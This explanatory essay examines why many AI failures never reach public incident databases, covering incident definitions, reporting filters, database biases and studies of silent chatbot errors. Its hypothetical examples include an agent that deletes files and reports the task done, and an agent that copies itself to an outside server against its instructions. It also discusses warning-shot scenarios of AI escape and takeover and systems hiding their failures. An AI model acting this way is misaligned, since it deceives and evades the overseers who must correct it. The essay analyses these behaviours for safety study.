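# Invisible AI Failures That Never Become Public Incidents

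## What counts as an AI failure, an incident and a warning shot

An invisible AI failure is one that never enters the public record. Outsiders learn of AI failures mainly from news reports, court filings and company statements. Before a failure appears in these sources, somebody has to notice it, connect it with the AI, keep some evidence and make it public. Since 2020, researchers and international bodies have used these sources to compile databases of AI incidents. The databases capture only a fraction of the harm that AI does, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. The missing cases make it harder to judge how often AI systems fail and whether there have already been warning signs of something worse.

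A 2026 court case shows how much the discovery of an AI failure can depend on who checks the work. On 18 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026), the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion in the case of Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained fabricated citations and misquoted authorities. Some of these were "hallucinations", things that an AI system makes up and presents as fact. The firm's lawyers had not followed its rules for preventing this, and its own review then missed the errors. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* puts the number at about 42. Opposing counsel, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors and told the firm.

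Now suppose the same invented precedent turns up in an internal memo instead. A junior lawyer asks an AI tool whether a client has a good claim, and the tool cites the precedent as defeating it. The partner reads the memo and advises the client to settle. Nobody looks the case up. The tool has made the same mistake as before, and the client may have given up money because of it, but this time no opposing counsel has a reason to check the case, so nobody writes to a judge and the mistake never reaches the news.

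### Failures, near misses and incidents

A failure is any case in which an AI system does something other than what its user, operator or developer intended or would accept, whether or not harm follows. An invented citation is still a failure if a junior lawyer catches it within five minutes. A failure that could have done harm but didn't, because someone intervened or by luck, is also a near miss.

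An incident is a failure or a harmful use that somebody has recorded as a distinct event under a stated definition. The term is narrower than "failure" because it requires a record, but it also covers harm people do with AI tools that work as designed, as when a swindler clones a voice. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus on the definition as of July 2025. Its working definition includes both events that did harm and events that could have but didn't.

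The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue that opened in 2020. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which sets out its current rules, defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system played a part. "Alleged" means that the editors do not rule on whether each claim is true. The AI's part need not be the main one, but the editors leave out an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

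The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm may be to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, a category that explicitly includes near misses.

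The two schemes classify the case of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights differently. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives it as an example of near harm, because the cars would have hurt someone if circumstances on the road had been different. The database therefore lists it as incident 8. By the wording of the OECD definitions, it is a hazard because it caused no harm.

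The choice of definition matters because people count incidents and compare the counts. In an older classification of 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database, 41 had caused harm and 15 were near misses. The classifiers could not tell whether the other 44 had caused harm. Anyone who applied the OECD's definition to those 100 would have to drop the 15 near misses and guess about the 44 unclear cases.

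The database also has a category below the incident, called the "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) illustrates it with a report that small alterations to street signs can fool a machine-learning system. No car had driven through an altered stop sign, so there was a weakness but no event. The OECD's terms make this a hazard too, so the same word covers both the cars that ran the lights and the sign that might fool a car. Paeth and colleagues planned to bring "issue" into line with "hazard", but the October 2026 guide still has "issue" and still counts near harm as an incident.

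The definition of "issue" covers alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". It therefore puts harm that has happened but gone unnoticed in the same category as harm that is merely possible. The editors could hardly do otherwise, since they can't write up an event that no one has seen.

The database's rules exclude some failures even when the editors could know about them. Atherton and McGregor treat an invented citation as an incident once it enters a consequential legal workflow, such as when a lawyer files it in court or a client relies on it. A private draft that someone corrects before use is normally a product error or an issue. They also presume against including errors that stay inside testing, and they interpret near harm more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts as near harm, but the same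 movement usually doesn't count if the robot detects it and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked.

The settled claim in the imagined memo would pass these tests, since the client relied on the invented case, but it is missing from the database because nobody knows there is anything to report.

### Unnoticed, unattributed, undisclosed

The memo is an example of an *unnoticed* failure, in which nobody saw that anything had gone wrong. This can happen even when no one is careless. Paeth and colleagues point to harms that build up across thousands of people and may be impossible to observe in any one of them. They name as a likely source recommendation algorithms, which may amplify misinformation or reinforce existing inequalities. A user who gets slightly worse recommendations has nothing to complain about, even if the total harm across all users is large.

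A failure is *unattributed* when somebody saw it but did not connect it with the AI. After the Prince Global motion, Sullivan & Cromwell reviewed its other filings in the matter. According to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, the firm found some clerical and non-substantive errors, but none that it believed to be AI-related. The firm may well have been right, but a wrong page number looks the same whether a person or an AI produced it, so an outsider has only the firm's belief to go on. A wholly invented case is easier to attribute to an AI tool, because lawyers seldom make up precedents by accident.

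The same difficulty could arise on a far larger scale. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, asks whether anyone could trace a pandemic back to AI if someone had used AI to cause it. The origin of COVID-19, for example, remains unresolved. Everyone would notice the pandemic, but it could still be missing from every list of AI incidents.

An *undisclosed* failure is one that somebody knew about, and knew to involve AI, but did not make public. AI companies are the obvious place to look for these, and some terms help to explain why:

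- An **agent** is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code terminal or an email account. The label on the product settles little. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to look at what the system really did, such as deleting files, sending messages or changing an account.
- A **log** is the stored record of what an AI system did, including its messages and its tool calls, the commands by which it operates those tools.
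- An **evaluation** is a test run in which a developer or an outside tester measures what a model can do or tends to do.
- **Internal deployment** is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before release.

An unreleased model, deployed internally as an agent on its developer's own software, might delete a directory it should not have touched and report the task as finished. An engineer might then read the log, restore the files from a backup and tell her team. Twenty people would know exactly what happened and why, but nobody outside the company could discover the failure for themselves, because the company holds the only log.

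"Invisible" therefore means absent from the public record. People inside the company may know about the failure without trying to hide it. The engineer may have no duty to report the deletion and may not think an outsider would care. The same deletion would instead have been unnoticed if nobody had opened the log, or unattributed if the engineer had blamed a faulty backup script.

The *visibility* of a type of failure is the probability that a failure of that type enters the public record. It is high for a driverless car hitting a pedestrian on a city street and very low for a wrong answer in a private chat. *Exposure* is the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened, counted, for example, in conversations, runs or users. A type of failure with low visibility and enormous exposure can be very common yet almost absent from incident databases.

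### Two senses of "warning shot"

Most AI failures, including invented citations, are weak evidence about catastrophic risk. They show that a system lacks some ability or that its users trusted it too much. People who worry about AI catastrophe pay more attention to *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues something its developers or users did not want, not merely that it is bad at its task. They have long asked whether a limited, survivable case of misalignment will come before a catastrophe, and they call such a case a warning shot.

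Kokotajlo (2020) made an early attempt to define the term in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, a question posted to LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. He defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the relevant actors, such as governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risk from AI, the risk that it destroys humanity or its future. He later specified in an edit that more than half of the relevant people who were sceptical or dismissive at the time had to change their minds. His example was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician, which escapes, tries to take over the world and gets only as far as North Korea before somebody stops it.

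Kokotajlo did not expect anything like that. He thought there was only a narrow range of ability between an AI too stupid to do frightening damage and one too clever to fail, and that an AI inside the range would probably realise this and wait. He found it most plausible that an AI would gamble on a slim chance because it had little to gain by waiting, and he gave something like that a probability of about 5%.

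Replies to *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* disputed both the forecast and the definition. One respondent expected plenty of visible trouble well short of a takeover, with AI employees embezzling funds and AI assistants threatening their users. He also expected systems to hide their failures. He thought the base rate would stay low, with occasional high-profile failures, and that such events would make it clear to most people that there was a serious problem. He considered the 50% bar too high, since even COVID-19 would probably fail it as a warning about worse pandemics. Another noted that a very well-written book could meet the definition, which is a problem because a book can change minds without any AI having done anything. A third wanted to measure what people did, and proposed counting an event if half of all AI capabilities researchers stopped work for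 six months or more. A frightened researcher might instead race to build advanced AI first, confident that he knew how to fix that particular fault.

These disagreements reflect two different ideas of a warning shot. In the *evidential* sense, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that is strong evidence of catastrophic risk, regardless of who knows about it. In the *social* sense, the event must also be widely known and change what people in power believe or do. Kokotajlo's definition is close to the social one, but it depends only on the effect, so the book counts. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term as "a non-existential public display of misalignment", which falls between the two senses because it requires an audience but does not require the audience to be persuaded.

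When an event is fully public, the only remaining difference between the evidential and social senses is how people react. A hidden event can be a warning shot in the evidential sense without being one in the social sense. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, instead of deleting a directory, copies itself to a server outside the company, although nobody asked it to and its instructions forbade it. An engineer notices within the hour, shuts it down and keeps the log. If that behaviour is strong evidence of catastrophic risk, it is a warning shot in the evidential sense from the moment it happens, and would be even if the engineer had never opened the log. It is not yet one in the social sense, because no minister or regulator has heard of it and sceptics have had no reason to change their minds. If the company publishes the log a year later, the evidence will be the same, but only then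 can it start to persuade people outside the company.

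## The steps between a failure and a public record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the way into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Somebody has to notice the harm, connect it with AI, keep a record and report it. A database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit that database's definition of an incident. Recording, capture and scope can stop even a failure that many people know about. For example, a local newspaper may have covered it without any contributor to a database seeing the article.

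### The six filters

Failures are easiest to detect when the harm is sudden and witnessed, as in a car crash, and hardest when no single moment looks like a failure. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes companion chatbots whose developers check safety one reply at a time. Each reply can follow the rules while the conversation makes a child emotionally dependent on the chatbot over several weeks. A parent who read any one evening's messages might find nothing to complain about.

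Attribution is simple when the AI is the product, as when a chatbot writes something shocking and a screenshot goes viral. It is harder when AI played only a part in a longer chain of events. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many large financial firms had suffered data breaches in attacks that used AI. They found several counts of breaches, but none showed how far the attackers had relied on AI. People can also suspect AI where there was none. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI. In seven of them, it was unclear whether anyone had used it. Such disputes can end in false accusations of dishonesty.

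A record is most likely to exist where a rule requires one. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required operators of automated cars to report certain crashes if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Most AI systems are not covered by such a rule. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. In their example, nobody affected can afford to pursue a claim, and the lender replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern, which may leave little to examine.

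Once a record exists, someone who holds it has to pass it on. A lawsuit or an official investigation can force disclosure, but companies and their staff often have reasons to keep quiet. Li and colleagues note that developers need not publish the faults they find while testing their products, and that people who use AI at work or university without permission may hide it. Failures that did little damage are probably the easiest to keep private. Verizon's annual figures on data breaches illustrate this for cybersecurity in general, not only for incidents involving AI. At large financial firms, confirmed breaches made up about 87% of recorded security incidents in the data for the 2025 report and about 96% in the data for the 2026 report. Mengesha and colleagues doubt that attackers succeed so often, and think it more likely that the firms dealt with lesser incidents internally and Verizon's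 sources never heard of them.

Someone still has to notice a published report. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database come across an article about an incident and submit it. Some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to search foreign news, but an article that none of them finds can stay out of the database indefinitely.

People define AI incidents differently, so a database may leave out a failure even when nobody disputes the facts. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), another public catalogue, has an entry about scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) thought that this case did not meet the OECD's definition of an incident.

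### A worked example

Let $p_1$ be the probability that somebody detects a failure of a given type, $p_2$ the probability that they connect it with the AI once they have detected it, and so on up to $p_6$, the probability that a report fits the database's scope once the database has picked it up. If the database counts as the public record, the visibility of that type of failure is

$v = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6$

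Each probability is the chance that a failure passes a filter, given that it has passed the earlier ones, so the formula holds even if the filters influence one another. Even a failure with an 80% chance of passing each filter has only about a 26% chance of passing all six.

The table uses invented numbers for a year with 1,000 quiet failures, such as wrong answers that cost people a little money, and 40 dramatic ones, such as crashes.

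| Filter | Chance that a quiet failure passes | Quiet failures left of 1,000 | Chance that a dramatic failure passes | Dramatic failures left of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 | 500 | 0.95 | 38 |
| Attribution | 0.6 | 300 | 0.95 | 36 |
| Recording | 0.8 | 240 | 0.95 | 34 |
| Disclosure | 0.2 | 48 | 0.8 | 27 |
| Capture | 0.5 | 24 | 0.9 | 25 |
| Scope | 0.9 | 22 | 0.95 | 23 |

There are 25 quiet failures for every dramatic one, but only about 2% of quiet failures reach the database, compared with about 59% of dramatic ones. Anyone who read only the database would therefore conclude that the two types are about equally common.

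The disclosure step removes more quiet failures than any other step. If people disclosed 40% of the quiet failures they had on record instead of 20%, the database would contain 43 of them rather than 22, even though the AI systems had failed just as often. Disclosing every dramatic failure would add only about six to the database.

### How the two main databases work

In mid-2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

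Volunteers supply the AI Incident Database's reports. Anyone can submit one, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a distinct incident. By mid-2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents listed in May 2024. The database had 962 incidents by March 2025, when Richards, Benn and Zilka downloaded it for *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Most submitters had sent a single report, while the most active were current or former editors. *From Incidents to Insights* warns that sampling bias heavily affects any statistics drawn from the database.

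These totals imply that the database has grown by roughly 30 to 35 incidents a month since May 2024, with little sign of acceleration. In 2025, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 300 million in January to about 850 million in December. Intake would stay this steady if the main limit were the time a small group has to read and edit, though the totals alone can't prove that.

The OECD monitor takes clusters of articles about the same event from a news-intelligence platform and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. It works with a rolling four-day window, so an article published after that may enter as a separate event. Newspapers often return to a case months or years later, for instance when a lawsuit begins. The monitor also picks up what Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, which are articles about a general pattern rather than one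 event.

The resulting overcount can be large. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm or suicide. They found 77 matching entries, which came down to three individual cases after they removed duplicates and composite narratives.

The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but one entry may stand for a single death and another for thousands of conversations. The same search there produced 12 entries for 2025: six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three composite narratives. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many harmful conversations these entries described, and got a total between 10,014 and 110,025, compared with two in 2024. Nearly all of the increase came from two composite entries, one of which was based on an OpenAI statement about how many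 of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. Editors also sometimes group several related events under one title, which makes the number of entries too low.

Despite the double counting, Mengesha and colleagues consider either database a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so much harm goes unreported. That seems right for most purposes, but treating a database's count as a lower bound is safer once someone has read the entries.

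### Which failures the databases favour

The failures most likely to enter the public record are sudden, novel and clearly caused by an AI product. They are also more likely to be recorded if they hurt a particular person who speaks English, has money and is willing to complain, and if they happen in a regulated industry.

Slow harms often go unrecorded because they seldom produce an event that anyone can report. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation accounted for 447, and addiction or compulsive use for only 79. The researchers caution against using these counts to rank how much harm each does. A parent can show the police a fake nude image of a classmate, whereas dependence on a chatbot builds up in private. Journalists, litigants, regulators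 or platforms reported all the cases, and none came from a child's own account.

The same bias may affect one of the main findings of Li and colleagues. They studied 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which both define an incident as a single event. They found that most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system themselves, many of them victims of deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people). They identified malicious use as a cause in 198 incidents and false statements by the AI in only 56. But they note that the press may over-report deepfake impersonation because it is sensational and easy to understand. They also acknowledge that the balance might change if the data included slow harms to users, such as addiction, isolation and the loss of critical thinking.

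Harms can go uncounted when they are spread too thinly for any one victim to notice. Very common harms can also disappear from incident counts once they stop being news. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend surveys and platform data for harms that are very widespread, such as sexual deepfakes, or too private for victims to report.

Language and geography also matter. Of the 905 incidents in AIAAIC in May 2024, Agarwal and Nene found that 424 concerned the United States alone. Britain had 59 and China 53, while India, the world's most populous country, had 21. The three outlets that supplied the most reports to the AI Incident Database were the *Guardian*, the *Verge* and the *New York Times*. Some of this imbalance may reflect differences in AI use between countries, so the shares alone do not measure reporting bias. Jiao and colleagues, whose sources were mostly in English, did not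 classify their incidents by country and warn against treating their figures as global.

### Counts, rates and trends

Even a complete and unbiased list of incidents would not show by itself whether AI systems were becoming safer, because people might simply be using them more. For a given type of failure, the expected number of records is

$N = E \times r \times v$

where $E$ is exposure, $r$ is the failure rate per unit of exposure and $v$ is visibility. A rise in $N$ could come from any of the three.

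Mengesha and colleagues found that US crashes involving automated cars and causing injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles over the same period, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 even though the number of crashes nearly doubled. The 2025 mileage is extrapolated from industry figures, but the error would have to be large to reverse the result.

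Mengesha and colleagues found a similar pattern for chatbots and self-harm, on weaker evidence. They estimate that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the number of bad responses rose while their share fell from about 60% to a third. The totals for bad responses are probably too high, because the estimate applies OpenAI's results for its own models on "challenging" conversations to all conversations about these subjects on all chatbots. The researchers' statistical model gave a 91% probability that the crash rate had fallen while exposure rose, but only 59% for the equivalent claim about chatbots.

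Their reply to worries about biased data is that a trend can be sound even when the totals are badly wrong. As long as the bias is stable and the analyst measures both periods in the same way, it cancels out. The algebra supports them:

$N_2/N_1 = (E_2/E_1) \times (r_2/r_1) \times (v_2/v_1)$

If a database catches 2% of failures in both years, the last term equals one, and twice as many failures produce twice as many records. The crash data is well suited to comparing years because operators have a standing duty to report, but a change in the rule or in how well companies follow it would distort the comparison.

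The cancellation works only for one type of failure at a time. Suppose that in the year after the fictitious one above, quiet failures double to 2,000, dramatic ones halve to 20, and every filter stays the same. Total failures almost double, but records rise by only about a fifth, from 45 to 55. Mengesha and colleagues reduce this problem by making the analyst specify who is at risk, what exposes them to it, what counts as harm and over what period.

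A narrow question doesn't keep visibility constant, however, as their own search for self-harm cases shows. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024, all about one case, and 77 for 2025, about three cases, so entries grew almost tenfold while cases tripled. These numbers are tiny, but they show how the overcount can grow even when the search is the same in both years, presumably because the press wrote far more about each case in 2025.

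Changes in how hard people look for failures can even reverse the recorded trend. Suppose AI companies start searching their logs and publishing what they find, so the chance of disclosure triples from 0.2 to 0.6, while the number of fictitious quiet failures falls by half, to 500. The database would then record about 32 quiet failures that year, up from 22, even though the actual number had halved.

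Who reports can also change. Verizon's count of breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between its 2025 and 2026 reports, while its count for the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attributed the fall to noise and to changes in which organisations had contributed data, and they declined to draw a trend. Reports can also arrive long after the event, so the most recent months tend to look better than they were, and the researchers' software leaves a three-month gap before counting.

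*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) made a broader attempt to compare incidents with usage, to find out whether AI was becoming more reliable per unit of use. Trout works for an AI underwriting company. The incident index combined entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on harmful content and banned accounts. The usage index combined measures such as active users and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to about 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to about 19 times, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by roughly 80%. The ratio also fell in 44 of the 45 variants that left out one or two of the data sources.

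Leaving out sources guards against one unusual series distorting the result, but not against a general fall in visibility. Visibility would have had to fall to about a fifth of its 2023 level for the underlying failure rate to have stayed the same. Trout and colleagues suspect that visibility did fall somewhat in the AI Incident Database. Public attention brings in more reports, but individual incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine, and they believe the second effect is much larger.

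Company figures can mislead in the opposite direction. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's count of content notices, moderation actions and child-safety reports grew about 5.1-fold, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. The count per message therefore fell only slightly. The true rate of violations may have fallen further, because a company that invests more in finding violations will find more of them.

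## Errors that users do not notice

The user is nearly always the only person in a position to notice a chatbot's failure, and they may have asked the question because they didn't know the answer. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure how often users let a failure pass without comment. Both work at the company Bigspin AI, and Potts is also at Stanford University.

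### The WildChat study

Potts and Sudhof took their conversations from WildChat, a public collection of 1,039,785 conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for publishing their conversations without identifying details. At the time, ChatGPT ran mainly on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Potts and Sudhof kept the English conversations, removed immediate refusals and anything explicit, adversarial or impossible to classify, and drew 100,000 of the rest at random.

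Potts and Sudhof call a failure *visible* if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the chatbot, complaining or repeating the request. A failure is *invisible* if the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and a conversation is *mixed* if the user objected to one failure and let another pass. A visible failure can still be missing from the public record. If a user types "that's wrong, try again", the failure is visible by this definition, but it will almost certainly never enter an incident database. "Silent" is a less confusing word for failures that drew no objection.

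The two researchers each read 100 conversations to work out what kinds of failure there were, then used AI models for the main analysis, which had two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each marked which of 63 signals were present in a conversation. Fifty of these concerned the chatbot, such as contradicting itself, and 13 concerned the user, such as expressing frustration. In the second stage, Opus 4.6 used a short report of those signals, including where the three models had disagreed, to make the final decision on whether the conversation contained a failure and of what kind. It was not given the conversation itself at this stage.

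It found a failure in 62,557 conversations (63%). Of these, 49,368 (79%) were silent, 7,632 (12%) visible and 5,557 (9%) mixed. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a company that monitored its chatbot for complaints and corrections would catch just 12% of failures. The company should also catch something in the mixed conversations, which would bring the figure to 21%.

### What silent failures look like

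Potts and Sudhof sort the silent failures into eight "archetypes", and one conversation can fit several. The most common is the *walkaway*, in which the user leaves without getting what they came for and doesn't say so. For example, someone asks how to get from one station to another in a wheelchair, receives general advice about booking assistance, and closes the window.

In a *silent mismatch*, the chatbot gives a competent answer to a different question. For example, a teacher wants a quiz to find out what her pupils already know about volcanoes, but gets one that tests a lesson they haven't had yet. The quiz looks fine, so she may only discover the problem in class, if at all.

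The *confidence trap* is a wrong answer that the chatbot states with certainty and the user accepts. For example, a volunteer writing a leaflet might ask when a local bridge opened, get an exact but wrong date with a plausible source attached, and print it. The invented precedent in the law firm's internal memo would be a failure of this kind. All of these failures can happen without the model deliberately misreporting anything. Each of the three was more common than all the visible failures combined.

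The remaining types mostly need a longer conversation:

- In *the drift*, the chatbot loses track of the request, so that a plea to shorten a cover letter turns into career advice.
- In *the death spiral*, a user asks three times for a table without the last column and gets the same table three times.
- In *the contradiction unravel*, the chatbot recommends taking a tablet with food and later, without admitting the change, on an empty stomach.
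- In *the partial recovery*, the chatbot repairs a spreadsheet formula after a complaint, but the formula still breaks on blank cells.

The eighth archetype, the *mystery failure*, is a catch-all for conversations that fit nowhere else. Only ten did.

### Newer models and the silent share

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, so Potts and Sudhof tested whether their findings still held. They took 2,000 conversations in which the user sent a single message, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 answer the same messages. The original answers failed 41.7% of the time. The newer models failed less than 10% of the time, but the vast majority of their failures still counted as silent.

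These two results are compatible because they have different denominators. The failure rate is the share of conversations that go wrong, while the silent share is the share of failures that users don't object to. Suppose an old model fails in 417 of 1,000 conversations and 79% of those failures are silent, for a total of 329 silent failures. If a newer model fails in 100 of 1,000 and the silent share is the same, 79 are silent. Users are much better off, but complaints still reveal only about one failure in five.

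Growing use can increase the total number of failures even if the failure rate falls. Daily ChatGPT messages rose nearly sixfold between 2024 and 2025, so a drop in the failure rate per message from 41.7% to 10% would have left about 40% more failures than before.

The share of errors that users do not notice may also rise, because the obvious faults seem to disappear first. When Sonnet 4.6 replaced the original model, answers marked as drifting off topic fell from 74 to zero and those marked as stalling the conversation fell from 167 to 8, but those that rested on an unstated assumption fell only from 316 to 199. Most people can see that an answer has gone off topic, but an answer built on a wrong assumption may read well.

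The re-run can't show whether people still overlook errors made by newer models, because no user saw the new answers. Each conversation consisted of one old message and one new reply, so nobody had a chance to object and almost any failure would count as silent.

The drop in the failure rate is better evidence, but it has weaknesses too. Potts and Sudhof argue that Opus 4.6 can reliably find the mistakes of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because it is far more capable. In the re-run, however, it judged its own answers and those of similar models, and it may miss mistakes that it would make itself. The messages were also about two years old, and people probably ask more of chatbots now.

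### How much of the 79% survives

The same problem affects the original study. In 63% of the 100,000 conversations, the user sent only one message. Some of these users must have spotted the error and gone to a search engine instead. Others got what they needed from an imperfect answer. The instructions to the annotating models nevertheless describe an invisible failure as one that the user "did not catch" or did not react to, which groups users who missed an error with those who noticed it but didn't reply.

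Among conversations with more than one user message, the share of failures that are silent drops to 50%. If every failure in a one-message conversation is silent, that figure implies that one-message conversations account for nearly three-quarters of all silent failures. Applying the 41.7% failure rate from the re-run to every one-message conversation gives a little over half. The two estimates should agree, and it isn't clear why they don't, but in both, most silent failures come from people who never wrote a second message.

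The walkaway category is especially unreliable because its main evidence is that the user stopped writing, which satisfied users also do. In an early version of the method, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the conversations instead of the signal reports, and they agreed on whether a conversation was a walkaway only 49% of the time.

The agreement figures for the final method look much better. On a sample of 10,000 conversations, the two models agreed 94% of the time about whether there was a failure and whether it was silent, visible or mixed. Cohen's kappa was 0.84, where 0 means annotators agree no more often than by chance and 1 means they always agree.

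However, the 94% seems to be an average over four yes-or-no questions, one for each label (silent, visible, mixed and no failure), so two annotators who give a conversation different labels still agree on two of the four questions. The figures for the separate labels imply that the models chose the same label for about 88% of conversations, and for just over 70% when they read the conversations themselves.

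Even the 88% figure overstates the method's reliability, because in the final version both models read the same report. If the report wrongly recorded a factual error, both would probably accept it. Agreement was weaker at the stage where models decided what had happened in the conversation, with a kappa of 0.49 on whether the chatbot had made a factual error. All these figures measure agreement between models, so they can't show how often a human expert would have agreed.

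The verdicts also don't distinguish serious failures from trivial ones. An answer counts as a failure if it is wrong, off-target or inadequate, so a recipe for six when the user wanted four could count the same as a wrong dose of medicine.

The 63% failure rate deserves even less trust than the silent share. While preparing their next paper, *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof discovered that a large number of WildChat conversations used the same prompt. The prompt, which went viral in 2023, told ChatGPT how to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and it mostly seems not to have worked. It accounted for 4,335 conversations in their new sample, all from before October 2024, or about a quarter of the conversations from that period. The original 100,000 conversations come from much the same months, so they may contain a similar proportion. After Potts and Sudhof removed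 this prompt and another unusual batch, the failure rate in the new sample was 33%. Some of the difference from 63% will be due to newer models, since the new sample runs to July 2025.

The data still support a more cautious finding. When users stayed in the conversation and could have objected, they didn't object to about half of the failures that the models identified. A company that counts complaints will therefore miss at least half of its chatbot's failures, and probably more, since it learns nothing from people who leave after one message. The WildChat data can't show how many of those failures did any harm.

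### Why skilled users record more failures

In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof examine whether people who are good at using AI catch more of its mistakes. They drew 1,000 English conversations a month, from May 2023 to July 2025, from a larger edition of WildChat. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate each user's fluency as minimal, low, moderate or high, based on behaviour such as refining a request over several messages. The main analysis covers 20,969 conversations.

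Among the least fluent users, 85.6% of failures were silent. Among the most fluent, only 22.1% were. But the fluent users also had far more failures, in 64% of their conversations compared with 24%. Putting these percentages together gives the following picture for every 100 conversations:

| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 24 | 64 |
| Silent only | about 21 | about 14 |
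| Visible only | about 3 | about 38 |
| Mixed | under 1 | about 12 |

Fluent users had fewer conversations in which every failure was silent, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 85.6% and 22.1%. It reverses when the mixed conversations are included, because about 26% of fluent users' conversations contained a failure they did not object to, compared with about 21% for the least fluent users.

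Fluent users fail more often mainly because they attempt harder tasks. On a five-point scale of complexity, their tasks averaged 3.1, while those of the least fluent users averaged 1.5. Building a financial model over 15 messages gives the chatbot many more chances to make a mistake than finding a synonym does. Some of the extra failures may also have been recorded only because the user objected. If a user writes that the third formula is wrong, the annotating models have an obvious sign of failure, but they could miss the same error in a conversation with a passive user.

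Potts and Sudhof tried to separate fluency from other differences with a regression that controlled for conversation length, task complexity and subject. Each step up the four-level fluency scale roughly doubled the odds that a failure would be visible, but raised the odds of a conversation with no failure by only about 12%. Each extra point of task complexity cut the odds of visibility by more than a third.

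The link between fluency and visible failure is partly circular. Sonnet 4.5 judged fluency from the same conversations in which the other models looked for objections. Passive acceptance was the strongest sign of low fluency, so a user who pushed back was likely to get a high rating for doing so. The regression can't remove this overlap. The study does support the more modest claim that failures become visible when users question the answers, whatever their other skills.

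### Where somebody has a reason to check

Errors are also easier to notice in some subjects than in others. Of the ten most common subjects in the first WildChat study, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. Potts and Sudhof attribute this to expert users and to code being easy to verify. Users don't need expertise to see that a program has crashed, but they may need it to notice that a program that runs has miscalculated. Silent mismatches were most strongly associated with creative writing, which has no equivalent of a crash. In a conversation, a person at least sees the answer, but people may not see the errors that agents make when acting on their own.

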